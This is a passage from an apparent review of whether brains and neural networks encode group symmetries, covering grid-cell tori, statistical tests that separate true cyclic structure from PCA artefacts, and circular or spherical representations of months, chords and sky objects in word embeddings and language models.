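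### Warped rooms, running wheels and flight

Experimenters had described hexagonal firing patterns and modules before theorists built these models, so other observations test the models more strictly. Dorrell and colleagues calculate that the lattices of two modules should differ in orientation by a small angle, between 3 and 8 degrees, because more positions would be hard to tell apart if the lattices were aligned. Recordings from rats agreed with this prediction in a rough comparison.

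Grid cells do not show exact translation symmetry everywhere. Their lattices bend in trapezoidal rooms, the spacing shrinks near walls, and the fields shift towards rewards. One possible explanation is that landmarks correct a regular code, which would be compatible with the group account. Recordings on the wheel-shaped track support this explanation, because the population activity still formed a torus even though the single-cell maps lost their regularity.

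The dimension of the torus is harder to reconcile with a code that adapts to each task. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a two-dimensional torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, even though movement along a line needs only one coordinate, for which a circle would be enough. On straight tracks, grid cell firing resembles a slice through a two-dimensional lattice.

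For three-dimensional space, Dorrell and colleagues predict regular lattices, and Xu, Song and colleagues predict a three-dimensional torus. Recordings from rats and bats show irregular firing fields instead. According to Xu, Song and colleagues, newer recordings from flying bats suggest that the animals reuse a two-dimensional torus and align it with their current plane of motion. If so, the brain does not derive a new code from each space's symmetry group. Group theory would then explain at most why a two-dimensional system suits animals that move mainly across surfaces.

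## How can a real group structure be told from a look-alike?

Circles, tori and sine waves also appear in data with no group behind them. To support a claim of learned irreps, the evidence has to be of a kind that would look different without the group. Each of the following tests guards against a particular error:

| Test | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare concentration with chance | Counting a decomposition that every function has |
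| Check for paired eigenvalues, a closed loop and equal spacing | Mistaking an ordered line for a cycle |
| Repeat the analysis with a wrong group | Crediting one group with what any group would show |
| Shuffle the labels | Crediting a symmetry with the effect of averaging |
| Predict held-out data | Choosing a symmetry that fits only noise |
| Ablate, rotate or swap the component | Taking a by-product for part of the computation |

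### Concentration against chance

Any function on a group, even a list of random numbers, is a sum of entries of irrep matrices, so the decomposition proves nothing by itself. The evidence is that a few isotypic components hold most of the total. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measures the power of a function f in an irrep ρ of dimension d by

$$P(\rho)=\frac{d}{|G|}\,\Bigl\lVert\sum_{g\in G} f(g)\,\rho(g)\Bigr\rVert^2,$$

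where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared sizes of the matrix entries. The powers of all irreps add up to the sum of f(g)². As with random initial weights, chance level is d²/|G|, or d²/(|G| − 1) after subtracting the function's mean.

Suppose a neuron's average activations are 3, −1 and −1 for the triangle's moves e, r and r², and 1, 0 and −2 for s, rs and r²s. They sum to zero, and their squares sum to 16. The sign irrep has a coefficient of 1 − (−1) = 2, so its power is 4/6, or 0.67. The two-dimensional irrep has the rest, which is 95.8% of the total. This is weak evidence of group structure, because chance level is 80% and about 30% of random functions would do at least as well. Storan and colleagues also report 95.8% for the leading plane of their chord embeddings, but their figure is strong evidence because their group has 24 elements and chance level is only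 17%.

Random numbers are too lenient a baseline for neural networks. Sivasankar's score assigns each neuron to the irrep in which its power is highest relative to chance. The score is 0 if the neurons are split evenly among the irreps and 1 if they are all assigned to the same one. For S₅, 95% of layers filled with random noise scored below 0.08, while 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.40. The measurement may create some of this structure, because it averages each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer.

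The score also needed a correction for complex irreps. On a commutative group of 72 elements, an artificial layer in which every neuron had the same frequency scored only 0.52. Rounding errors had split the votes between the frequency and its complex conjugate, which are equally strong in real data. Counting the two as one raised the score to 1.

### Waves without a cycle

Principal component analysis produces waves from almost any smooth data. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) demonstrates this for signals in neuroscience. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that smoothness in time or space is enough to produce oscillating components, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

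Small differences in timing can have the same effect. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i responds slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. Its activity is approximately aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t), where aᵢ is the strength of its response. The analysis separates z(t) and its slope z′(t) into different components, which resemble the first waves of a Fourier series.

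PCA can produce waves even from a random walk. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that principal component k of a long walk in very many dimensions follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. Component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arc.

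Statisticians call such arcs horseshoes. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) derive them for items on a line whose similarity falls off exponentially with distance. In their data, the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives formed two horseshoes, one for each party. A member's position along the curve roughly matched how liberal or conservative the member was.

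### Twelve items on a line and on a ring

An arc can curve far enough to look like most of a circle, so it helps to compare the two cases in numbers. Take twelve successive positions of a random walk in many dimensions, and twelve positions of a walk that has to return to its start after the twelfth step. The first walk gives a line of items and the second a ring with exact cyclic symmetry. With steps of average squared length 1 for the open walk, the components are:

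| | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in components 1 and 2 | 61.6%, 15.7% | 31.3%, 31.3% |
| Variance in components 3 and 4 | 7.2%, 4.2% | 8.4%, 8.4% |
| Distance between neighbours in the first two components | 0.23 to 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the last item to the first | 3.10 | 0.41 |

The ring's eigenvalues come in pairs, while the line's first eigenvalue is about four times its second. The ring's last item is as close to its first as any two neighbours are, while the line's ends stay far apart. Items are equally spaced on the ring but crowd together near the ends of the line. The variance explained by a two-dimensional plot does not distinguish a real ring from a line, because it is higher for the line (77%) than for the ring (63%).

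The number of cycles in each wave also helps distinguish a ring from a line. Karkada and colleagues prove that waves on a ring complete a whole number of cycles, while those on a line generally do not. In the horseshoe model of Diaconis and colleagues, the first two waves complete 0.58 and 1.02 cycles from one end to the other.

Paired eigenvalues alone are weak evidence of group structure. In the voting data, the second and third eigenvalues were 0.00764 and 0.00634, which are closer to equal than the leading pair for the months in Wikipedia text, yet political opinion is not cyclic. The pair arises because each party has its own left-to-right wave, and the two waves are about equally strong. Checking whether the curve closes would distinguish this case from a real cycle.

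*Context Is King* (2026) checked for a closed ring in several ways, using language models whose prompts imposed a ring order on a set of concepts. The main measure compared the similarities between the concepts with those in an ideal ring. Across eight models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how flat the ring was and 0.83 with the models' behaviour. A fitted probe and persistent homology, the method of growing balls used on grid cells, also supported the ring. But both correlations are across models of different sizes and families, so they give little evidence about variation within one model.

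A plot can also fail to show a real cycle. McCracken and colleagues found that plotting two principal components against each other gave a circle if they had the same frequency and a looping Lissajous curve otherwise. In one network, the first and third components, with frequencies 35 and 8, did not form a circle, but the third and fourth, both with frequency 8, did.

Two-dimensional plots can also make a loop look simpler than it is. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that published circles of weekdays and months look considerably distorted in three dimensions. This distortion is compatible with cyclic symmetry, because the third dimension may hold part of a faster wave. If the symmetry is real, that wave should complete a whole number of cycles around the loop and have a partner of similar strength.

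### The wrong group

A neuron can look concentrated in the irreps of a group that has nothing to do with the task. For example, in multiplication modulo 7, suppose that one neuron follows a single cycle of a cosine, and another the matching sine, when the nonzero numbers are listed as powers of 3 (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5). Both neurons then have all their power at frequency 1. If the numbers are listed from 1 to 6 instead, both still look concentrated, but at different frequencies, with 89% of the cosine neuron's power at frequency 3 and 75% of the sine neuron's at frequency 1.

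Sivasankar used this idea as a control. The study trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113 and scored the same activations with the answers ordered by powers (the correct order), by size and at random. In all 60 networks, the score for the order by powers reached 0.5 first. This comparison favours the correct order, because even untrained networks score higher in it. For a modulus of 97, 95% of untrained networks scored below 0.24 by powers and below 0.05 by size. Sivasankar therefore also required each score to rise by the same amount above its own 95% limit. The correct order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each modulus.

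For each of six finite groups, the study then compared the group's irreps with those of a cyclic group of the same size. For S₅, this means treating the 120 permutations, in random order, as the hours of a 120-hour clock. With the fixed threshold, the correct irreps came first in nearly every network. With equal rises, they still came first significantly more often in every setting tried for four of the groups, in 7 of 10 settings for C₅ × C₅, and in no setting for the symmetries of a regular 16-gon.

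The way the score is calculated may partly explain the exception. For non-commutative groups, it leaves out one-dimensional irreps, which held about half the power in the 16-gon networks. Including them helped, but the difference was still not significant.

A wrong group can also be partly right. The training data listed the 16-gon's rotations before its reflections, so treating the elements as a cyclic group in that order captured much of the true structure. An artificial layer with perfect irrep structure scored 0.61–0.67 this way, compared with 0.21–0.27 in random orders. For S₅, the score in random orders was only 0.03–0.06. Groups with the same character table, such as the dihedral and dicyclic groups compared earlier, are even harder to tell apart.

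It also matters when in training the score is measured. By the end, most neurons in the networks trained on the six groups had nearly the same activation pattern, so they agreed in any basis, and the scores in random orders rose to around 0.5. An early lead for the right group is informative, but a high score before grokking is not evidence that a circuit has formed. All 179 runs that grokked had memorised the training set first, so anything that changes during memorisation will also precede grokking.

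### Shuffled labels and unseen data

One can test whether a table of similarities has a symmetry by replacing each entry with the average of all entries that the group maps to one another. The fraction of the table's variation that remains, R², measures how close the table is to having that symmetry. For the seven weekdays, this replaces the 21 similarities between different days with three averages, one for each distance around the week. Even a table of random numbers would keep about 10% of its variation.

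Shuffling the labels gives a better comparison because it keeps the actual numbers. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven places on a ring. If the true assignment gives a much higher R² than nearly all the others, the averaging alone cannot explain the fit. Storan and colleagues tried 2,000 random relabellings of their chords, and none fit nearly as well as the true labelling.

The test cannot distinguish the calendar order of the weekdays from some other orders. Of the 5,040 assignments, 42 put exactly the same pairs together and so give the same R², including the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. This also means the p-value can never fall below 42/5,040, or 1/120. The eigenvalues can distinguish that order from the calendar, because if similarity falls off gradually in calendar order, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the wave with one cycle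 per calendar week.

R² also cannot show which of two nested groups is the better description, because the larger group forces more entries to be equal and so never fits the observed table better than its subgroup does. A fair comparison uses data left out of the fit, where a model with more free numbers can predict worse because it has fitted noise. Storan and colleagues' chord table has 300 free numbers with no symmetry imposed, 26 under the smaller group and 19 under the larger. The model with 19 predicted unseen pieces about as well as the others, which supports the larger group.

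### Testing whether the network uses the structure

Everything described so far could be true of a structure that the rest of the network does not use. Deleting the relevant directions, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, tests whether the network depends on them. In Sivasankar's work, removing the layer that the score measures from one earlier network trained on modular addition reduced accuracy by only 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component reduced it by at least 88. The agreement between neurons in that layer may therefore accompany the main computation without carrying it out. An earlier version of the paper called this agreement a cause of grokking, but Sivasankar withdrew the claim because the experiment behind it had changed the weight decay and not the agreement itself.

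Rotation is a more specific test than deletion. Suppose a network stores the day of the week on three circles, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Changing Tuesday to Wednesday requires rotating their planes by 51.4, 102.9 and 154.3 degrees, respectively. If the later layers read the day from these circles, these rotations should move the output forward by one day from any starting day, and applying them twice should move it by two. Rotating randomly chosen planes by the same angles serves as a control, since any large disturbance can change an answer.

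Rotating only one of the circles produces a point that represents no day, so a failure would not be evidence against a group structure. Likewise, where Zhang and Li's recurrent networks combined two irreps, the predictions reliably changed only when the researchers copied both. A successful rotation shows that later layers read the stored position, but not that the network itself rotates anything when it computes.

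### How far a function fixes the hidden geometry

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still arrange their hidden features differently. With ReLU neurons, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output. Doing this to all the neurons of one frequency makes that frequency's variance a hundred times larger. A plot of the hidden layer might then show one circle where it previously showed several of similar size.

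In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study weight changes that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer. They prove that, in the hidden layer, these changes can only rescale features, duplicate them or merge duplicates, and add or remove features that have no net effect on the output. The table of similarities between inputs is then the sum of an essential part, from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part.

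The main example is a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Training pairs of ReLU neurons on this task gave six solutions in two families, whose similarity tables were almost uncorrelated. Adding a neuron with no influence on the output, duplicating it and scaling up both copies moved a network from one family towards the geometry of the other without changing its function.

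The range of possible geometries grows with the number of neurons, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs, the correlation between the similarities of the representations and any chosen table of similarities can be arbitrarily close to perfect. For the seven days of the week, 20 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. The similarities between the days could then follow those of points on a circle or a line, whatever function the network computes.

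These examples are constructed, and training may rarely produce anything so extreme. But geometry does vary between trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found both discs and tori in the first layers of networks trained on modular addition. At the logits, the discs had become rings and the tori had become nearly uniform circles, so the geometries were more alike near the output.

Preferring small weights can remove most of the freedom. Theiss and colleagues consider the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that these changes connect. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary part vanishes and only one similarity table remains, in which each feature's weight depends on its contribution to the function. Weight decay pushes training in this direction, but training may not reach the minimum.

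A unique similarity table would also have to share the task's symmetry. Suppose the group permutes the inputs and outputs of an equivariant network. Permuting the input and undoing the permutation at the output, as in the proof by Shahverdi and colleagues, gives a second network with the same function and the same sum of squares. If both networks must have the same similarity table, the features lie on orbits. This argument holds only if the changes that Theiss and colleagues study connect the two networks. They do not claim that these changes connect every pair of networks with the same function, and their results do not extend to differences between the layers of a deep network.

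## Do word statistics have the symmetries the explanation needs?

In the clock and permutation tasks, researchers chose a group and built the data from it. Ordinary text isn't built that way, so the claim about months or musical chords depends on which words people use together, which researchers can check directly by counting.

### From word counts to vectors

Word2vec, a widely used word-embedding program, goes through a text and adjusts a vector for each word. It pulls together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes the others apart. An earlier analysis led by Karkada showed that this is approximately the same as choosing the matrix W, with one row per word, that minimises

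$$\lVert WW^{\top}-M^{\star}\rVert^2 .$$

An entry of the co-occurrence matrix M* is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they occur together three times as often. No entry exceeds 2. The vectors have far fewer entries than the vocabulary has words, so W can reproduce only the leading eigenvectors of M*.

The match is only approximate. Karkada and colleagues found that M* for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and no matrix of the form WWᵀ can reproduce the negative ones. Giving each word a second vector for its role as context solves this problem, but then any invertible linear map of the word vectors fits equally well, so the exact shape of a figure depends partly on how training starts. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves well but usually not their absolute sizes.

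In word embeddings computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, the months formed a loop and the years a rippled curve, as they do in language models. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components of the embeddings varied slowly across the map, as they would if co-occurrence depended only on the distance between states. The language model Gemma 2 2B had similar components for the states.

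Karkada and colleagues also set every entry of M* for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The information about their order came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Ten such words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

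So the symmetry need not be visible in the months' own counts. In the model that Karkada and colleagues use to explain this, every seasonal word has a peak date. The peaks are evenly spread over the year, and each word's frequency rises and falls around its peak in the same way. Co-occurrence then depends only on the time between two words' peaks, whether the words are two months or "ski" and "December". The time of year has a cyclic symmetry, and the words share it to the extent that these assumptions hold.

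### The theorem for other groups

In the general theorem of Storan and colleagues, a finite group G carries each word to every other in exactly one way, so its elements can label the words. The entry of M* for words g and h is then some function C(g⁻¹h). For each irrep ρ of dimension d, the counts give a single d×d matrix,

$$\hat C(\rho)=\sum_{k\in G}C(k)\,\rho(k).$$

If u is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, then substituting h = gk gives

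$$\sum_{h}C(g^{-1}h)\,\rho(h)u=\rho(g)\sum_kC(k)\rho(k)u=\lambda\,\rho(g)u .$$

Each coordinate of ρ(g)u, taken as a function of the word g, is therefore an eigenvector of M*. After scaling, word g sits at

$$\sqrt{\lambda d/|G|}\;\rho(g)u .$$

The matrix Ĉ(ρ) has d eigenvectors, so an irrep of dimension d contributes up to d separate figures, each in its own d-dimensional space and with its own size. Figures with a negative λ do not appear in the embedding, and neither do small ones if the embedding has too few dimensions. Only the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ĉ(ρ) depend on the text.

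For words on a sphere, the same argument gives spherical harmonics. Each degree appears only once, because the rotations about the axis through a point fix only one direction in each irreducible representation of the rotation group.

### Months and Bach's chords

The first test repeats the known result for months, on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Averaging M* over equal distances preserved 87% of the variation. The leading four components formed two approximate circles, with median steps of 31 and 66 degrees per month, where exact symmetry requires 30 and 60. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels. The prediction uses the same counts as the embeddings and allows a rotation or reflection in each plane, so the cosine measures how nearly symmetric the months are and doesn't test predictions on new data.

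The second test uses a non-commutative group that acts on the 12 major and 12 minor triads, which are three-note chords. Transposition moves every chord up by the same number of semitones, and inversion reverses the direction of the intervals between notes, which swaps major and minor. Together, these operations form a dihedral group of 24 elements. For any two triads, exactly one element takes the first to the second.

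Storan and colleagues extracted 24,374 chords from 371 chorales by Bach and counted which triads occurred within three chords of each other. They then averaged the table under several candidate symmetries:

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| All 24 triads on one ring | 13 | 0.699 |
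| Each minor triad merged with its relative major, on a ring of 12 | 7 | 0.632 |
| The PLR group | 19 | 0.442 |
| Separate rings for major and minor | 15 | 0.440 |
| Transposition and inversion, with conjugate elements treated alike | 9 | 0.435 |

Adding inversion to transposition removes seven free parameters and barely worsens the fit. The PLR group, whose basic moves change one note of a triad and keep the other two, is a strong control. It is the same dihedral group in the abstract and also leaves 19 free parameters, but it explains only about half as much. Neither the abstract group nor the number of free parameters accounts for the fit, so the evidence favours a particular action on the chords.

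The last row tests a stricter assumption, that C takes the same value on conjugate group elements. This is the closest counterpart of "co-occurrence depends only on distance" for a non-commutative group. If it held, Schur's lemma would make all the figures from one irrep equal in size. The chorales clearly violate this assumption, so the explanation needs the full matrix Ĉ(ρ) rather than characters alone.

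In each plane, the theorem places the major triad m semitones above C at the angle 30hm + φ degrees and the matching minor triad at 30hm − φ, for some whole number h from 1 to 5. The counts determine h and φ. In the leading plane h is 5, so each semitone is a step of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are neighbours, so the plane shows the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98 in this plane, compared with 0.40 for shuffled chords. It fell to 0.94 in the second plane and 0.80 in the third.

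A test on separate chorales gives more independent support. Using 12 chorales, the model with transposition and inversion predicted the embeddings of unseen chorales with a cosine of 0.892. The raw table needed about 50 chorales to do as well. The symmetry therefore holds closely enough that assuming it reduces the data needed.

The circle of fifths also appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91. This is weaker support for the theory because Storan and colleagues chose the third layer on the grounds that its leading components belonged mainly to the right irrep, and they estimated C from the similarities between activations. The result shows that the layer has approximately the right symmetry, but it doesn't show that this symmetry follows from chord counts.

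### The night sky in large language models

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it, none of which mentioned coordinates, such as "stargazers spot X right beside".

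In six of the models, a linear map from the eight leading principal components to positions on the celestial sphere worked well at locating objects left out of the fit. In these models' best layers, the map explained 65–85% of the variance, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared two candidates for the layout, a sphere and a flat star chart. A flat chart has a coordinate that jumps where its left and right edges meet in the sky. When they split the distances between activations into contributions from each coordinate of the two candidates, the jumping coordinate contributed nothing. They also found no sign of the stars' actual distances from Earth. The orbit of a single vector would put all the objects at the same distance from the centre, but constellations lay further out than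 stars.

The sphere also depended strongly on the prompt. For general sentences about an object's age, name or discovery, it almost vanished from the eight leading components and was weak even in the first 32. The researchers chose the 25 prompts from a more varied set by keeping the type that worked best. The models can also locate objects in the sky much more accurately than the sphere would suggest. When asked for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven, placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open what the sphere is for and whether co-occurrence explains it.

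Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations to address the second question. If similarity depends only on angle, the sphere should be the first block of a series, with harmonics of degree 2 and 3 in later components. They found the degrees in roughly this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, they searched the first four components for the three-dimensional subspace closest to the degree-1 harmonics. The average cosine with the true positions was 0.92, against 0.12 when they shuffled the objects and repeated the search. A similar search for degree 2 in components 5 to 12 gave 0.73, against 0.17 with shuffled objects.

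The order of the degrees is weak evidence of rotational symmetry. Low-degree harmonics are the slowest variations on a sphere, and they would dominate almost any smooth map from the sky to activations, just as slow waves dominate smooth data on a line. A more specific test measures how much of the similarity between two objects is explained by the angle between them alone. In Mistral Large 2, angle explained 49%, compared with 0.2% for shuffled objects. Among the other models, it explained from 7% in gpt-oss-120b to 58% in Qwen3-235B. Angle clearly matters, but in most of the models more than half of the variation depends on something else, such as whether an object is a star or a constellation.

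### Can star guides explain the sphere?

Connecting the sphere to text requires text whose word counts reflect the angles between sky objects. The counts in the 17 million words of Wikipedia that gave the circle of months did not. Across pairs of sky objects, the correlation between M* and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.01. Many star names, such as Peacock, Mimosa and Algol, also have other meanings.

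Storan and colleagues then tested 24 public-domain astronomy books and kept the four in which the same correlation was significantly positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.45. The four books contain 131,000 words in total and mention 39 objects often enough to analyse. The three leading components of their M* matched the true positions with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects.

Four books passed, more than chance would explain. A 5% threshold would let through about one of 24 unrelated books, and all four had p-values of about 0.01 or less. The bigger problem is that the selection is circular. The cosine of the angle between two objects is exactly the similarity that degree-1 harmonics produce, so choosing books by this correlation selects those with a degree-1 component. The shuffled comparison uses the same four books, so it does not correct for this selection. Storan and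 colleagues note that passing the test does not guarantee a sphere in the embeddings, but it makes one much more likely.

Degree 2 is a fairer test because the selection did not directly favour it. Its cosine was 0.39, while 95% of shuffles scored below 0.35, so the support is real but slight.

The selection does have a plausible reason. Some books move across the sky, describing neighboring objects in turn, while others are organized around mythology or the use of telescopes. *Astronomy for Young Folks*, for example, returns to the same famous objects month after month, and its correlation was −0.08. The theory requires writing in which the distance between two objects in the sky determines how close together they are mentioned in the text, and such writing exists but is uncommon.

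The researchers attribute the gap between 0.55 for the books and 0.92 for the language model to the amount of text. They simulated counts from a perfectly symmetric source fitted to the books. At the books' actual size, 0.55 was a high but possible result, and 32 to 64 times as much text gave about 0.92. That is roughly 4 to 8 million words, and a large model could easily have been trained on that much. When similarity is averaged over all pairs at a given angle, it also falls with angle in nearly the same way in the books and the model. The correlation between the two curves is 0.95, although any two smoothly falling curves correlate strongly.

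None of this shows that the model's sphere came from such text. The theorem covers word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, but the activations come from layer 72 of a deep network and change with the prompt. Prompts about neighbouring objects might lead the model to use word statistics from star guides, or to compute neighbours from positions it learned in catalogues. Training similar models with and without star guides would help distinguish these explanations.

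### Symmetry in the predictions

A language model learns to predict the next word, so its training targets can have a symmetry that pair counts lack. In the simplified model of Du and colleagues, the logits are the product WH, where the matrix W holds the output vectors of the candidate words and the matrix H holds the network's final vectors for the prompts. The sum of squared entries is at most E_W for W and at most E_H for H.

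In the paper's example, a project that starts on Monday might end on Tuesday in 50% of cases, Wednesday in 30% and Thursday in 20%, with the same pattern shifted for every other starting day. The proof takes any set of logits and shifts each prompt's logits back so that the seven patterns line up. Averaging the aligned logits does not require larger weights, and it cannot increase the error because the error is a convex function of the logits. The best logit matrix is therefore circulant, meaning that each column is the previous one shifted by a day.

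This reduces the problem to finding one column z. The limits on the weights become a limit on the Fourier coefficients of z,

$$\sum_{k}|\hat z_k|\le\sqrt{E_WE_H}.$$

The matrix of inner products between the output vectors is also circulant, and its eigenvalue at frequency k is proportional to |ẑ_k|. So the prediction task determines the size of each circle, as the co-occurrence counts do for word embeddings. The conclusion about the output vectors still holds for several families of prompts at once, provided each family is cyclic.

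Du and colleagues tested both of their predictions on three open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-7B and RWKV7-7.2B. To test whether words in a cycle have circulant inner products, they used the output vectors of the weekdays. To test whether interchangeable words form a simplex, they used the output vectors of "fork", "knife", "plate", "cup" and "glass". They measured how far each table of inner products was from the nearest circulant or simplex table, and found patterns consistent with the theory.

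The test of the final vectors H used two sets of prompts. One set asked for tomorrow's weekday, given today's. The other gave one primary colour and asked which other primary to mix with it to make orange, green or purple. The six colour prompts have only three answers, and the theory predicts that prompts with the same answer will have similar vectors, as they did in all three models. But almost any good predictor would show the same pattern, since a network that gives two prompts the same answer usually has similar final vectors for them.

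The weekday prompts have a different weakness. When a model is certain of the answer, each of the seven targets assigns probability 1 to a different day. Every permutation of the days leaves this set of targets unchanged, so the theorem for interchangeable words also applies and predicts equal distances between all the days. Points at equal distances form a simplex, whose distance table is also circulant, so a small distance from a circulant table does not imply a circle. A circle requires uncertain answers that favour nearby days, as in the project example.

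The theorems also require at least as many dimensions as candidate words. A model easily meets this requirement for the seven weekdays, but its whole vocabulary is much larger than its number of dimensions. Du and colleagues leave open both that case and the case where targets are only approximately symmetric.

### Which word families qualify

A group can map every word in a family to every other only if each row of the similarity table contains the same numbers, though their order can differ. Most categories fail this condition. If "dog" has high scores with most other animals and "ocelot" with only a few, no symmetry of the table can map one to the other. Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many word families will have no such symmetry, and that they chose months, chords and sky objects because these do. Three successes among families chosen this way are little evidence of how common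 the symmetry is in language.

M* divides out how common each word is, so "December" can be more frequent than "February" without breaking the symmetry. The theorem of Du and colleagues doesn't correct for frequency. It gives all seven weekday prompts equal weight, so a text that mentions Friday more often than Tuesday violates its assumptions. M* still doesn't remove differences in what people write about. In Karkada and colleagues' results, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those wars.

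Ambiguous words cause larger errors. In the Wikipedia sample used by Storan and colleagues, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month, and about 3,129 of these seem to refer to the month. Suppose the month occurs near "June" 12 times as often as chance predicts, and the verb as often as chance predicts. The M* entry for the pair should then be 1.69, but counting both senses together lowers it to 0.95. Filtering out the verb improved the average match for the months from 0.90 to 0.96.

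A language model can use context to do this filtering. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that made it clear "May" was a month, and the months became more circular from layer to layer. But some patterns came from how the model splits text into pieces. It splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors. For the US states, the leading component mainly separated names with two pieces, such as New York, from the rest.

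Open-ended scales such as years and numbers have no cyclic group of symmetries. Shifting the years from 1700 to 2020 by one pushes 2020 off the end of the list, so the shift does not permute the list. If similarity depends only on the gap between two years, the only guaranteed symmetry is the reversal that swaps the first year with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. Its two irreps imply only that one can choose each component to be symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle year.

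Waves on such a scale generally do not complete whole cycles, and to derive them Karkada and colleagues had to also assume that similarity falls off exponentially with the gap. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues report in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* that different families of language models learn equivalent sinusoidal structures for numbers, and that these representations are largely interchangeable between models. For numbers, then, neither the sine waves nor the agreement between models is evidence of a cyclic group.

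## Do language models compute with group actions on concepts?

A language model that stores the months on a circle could find which month comes three months after November by rotating November's point a quarter turn. It could also look the answer up in a memorised list, or convert November to 11, add 3 and convert 14 back into a month. The months may lie on the same circle in all three cases, so distinguishing these methods requires evidence of what the model does with the circle.

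### What an action on activations requires

Let h(m) be the model's activation vector for month m. The operation "k months later" acts on these vectors as the clock group does if there is a map T_k for each k such that

$$T_k\,h(m)=h(m+k)\ \text{ for every month } m,\qquad T_jT_k=T_{j+k},\qquad T_{12}=I.$$

The first condition requires a single map for each operation that works for all twelve months. The other two require the maps to compose as the shifts do, which also gives each map an inverse, since T₁₂₋ₖ undoes T_k.

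Such maps are easy to find when there are enough dimensions. Activation vectors in Mistral 7B have 4,096 entries, so the vectors for the twelve months will normally be linearly independent. There is then a matrix for each of the 479,001,600 ways to permute the months, even the meaningless ones, and these matrices compose correctly. A fit is informative only if it holds in few dimensions or on data not used to fit it. For example, if the months lie in a plane, the 2×2 matrix for "three months later" is determined by two months and can be tested on the other ten.

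To compute with the action, the model also needs components that use the word "three" to select T₃ and then apply it to the month.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and clustered similar dictionary vectors. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some clusters placed the days of the week or the months on a circle in calendar order. In Mistral, "winter" lay between December and January. Engels and colleagues call such features irreducible, meaning that they do not split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. This is a statistical definition, different from the one in representation theory.

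They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 for weekdays and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so having the circle is not enough to do the arithmetic.

To test whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, the researchers fitted a plane in which the activations for the starting day or month formed a circle. They moved a prompt's point to the position of another day and replaced the rest of that activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and the results suggest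 that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

These interventions show that later layers use the circle to get the starting day, but not that they rotate it to find the answer. The evidence about the answer is more indirect. In layer 25 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues removed everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of days alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model may use a clock or pizza algorithm, but did not test this.

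### Seven positions or a continuous ring

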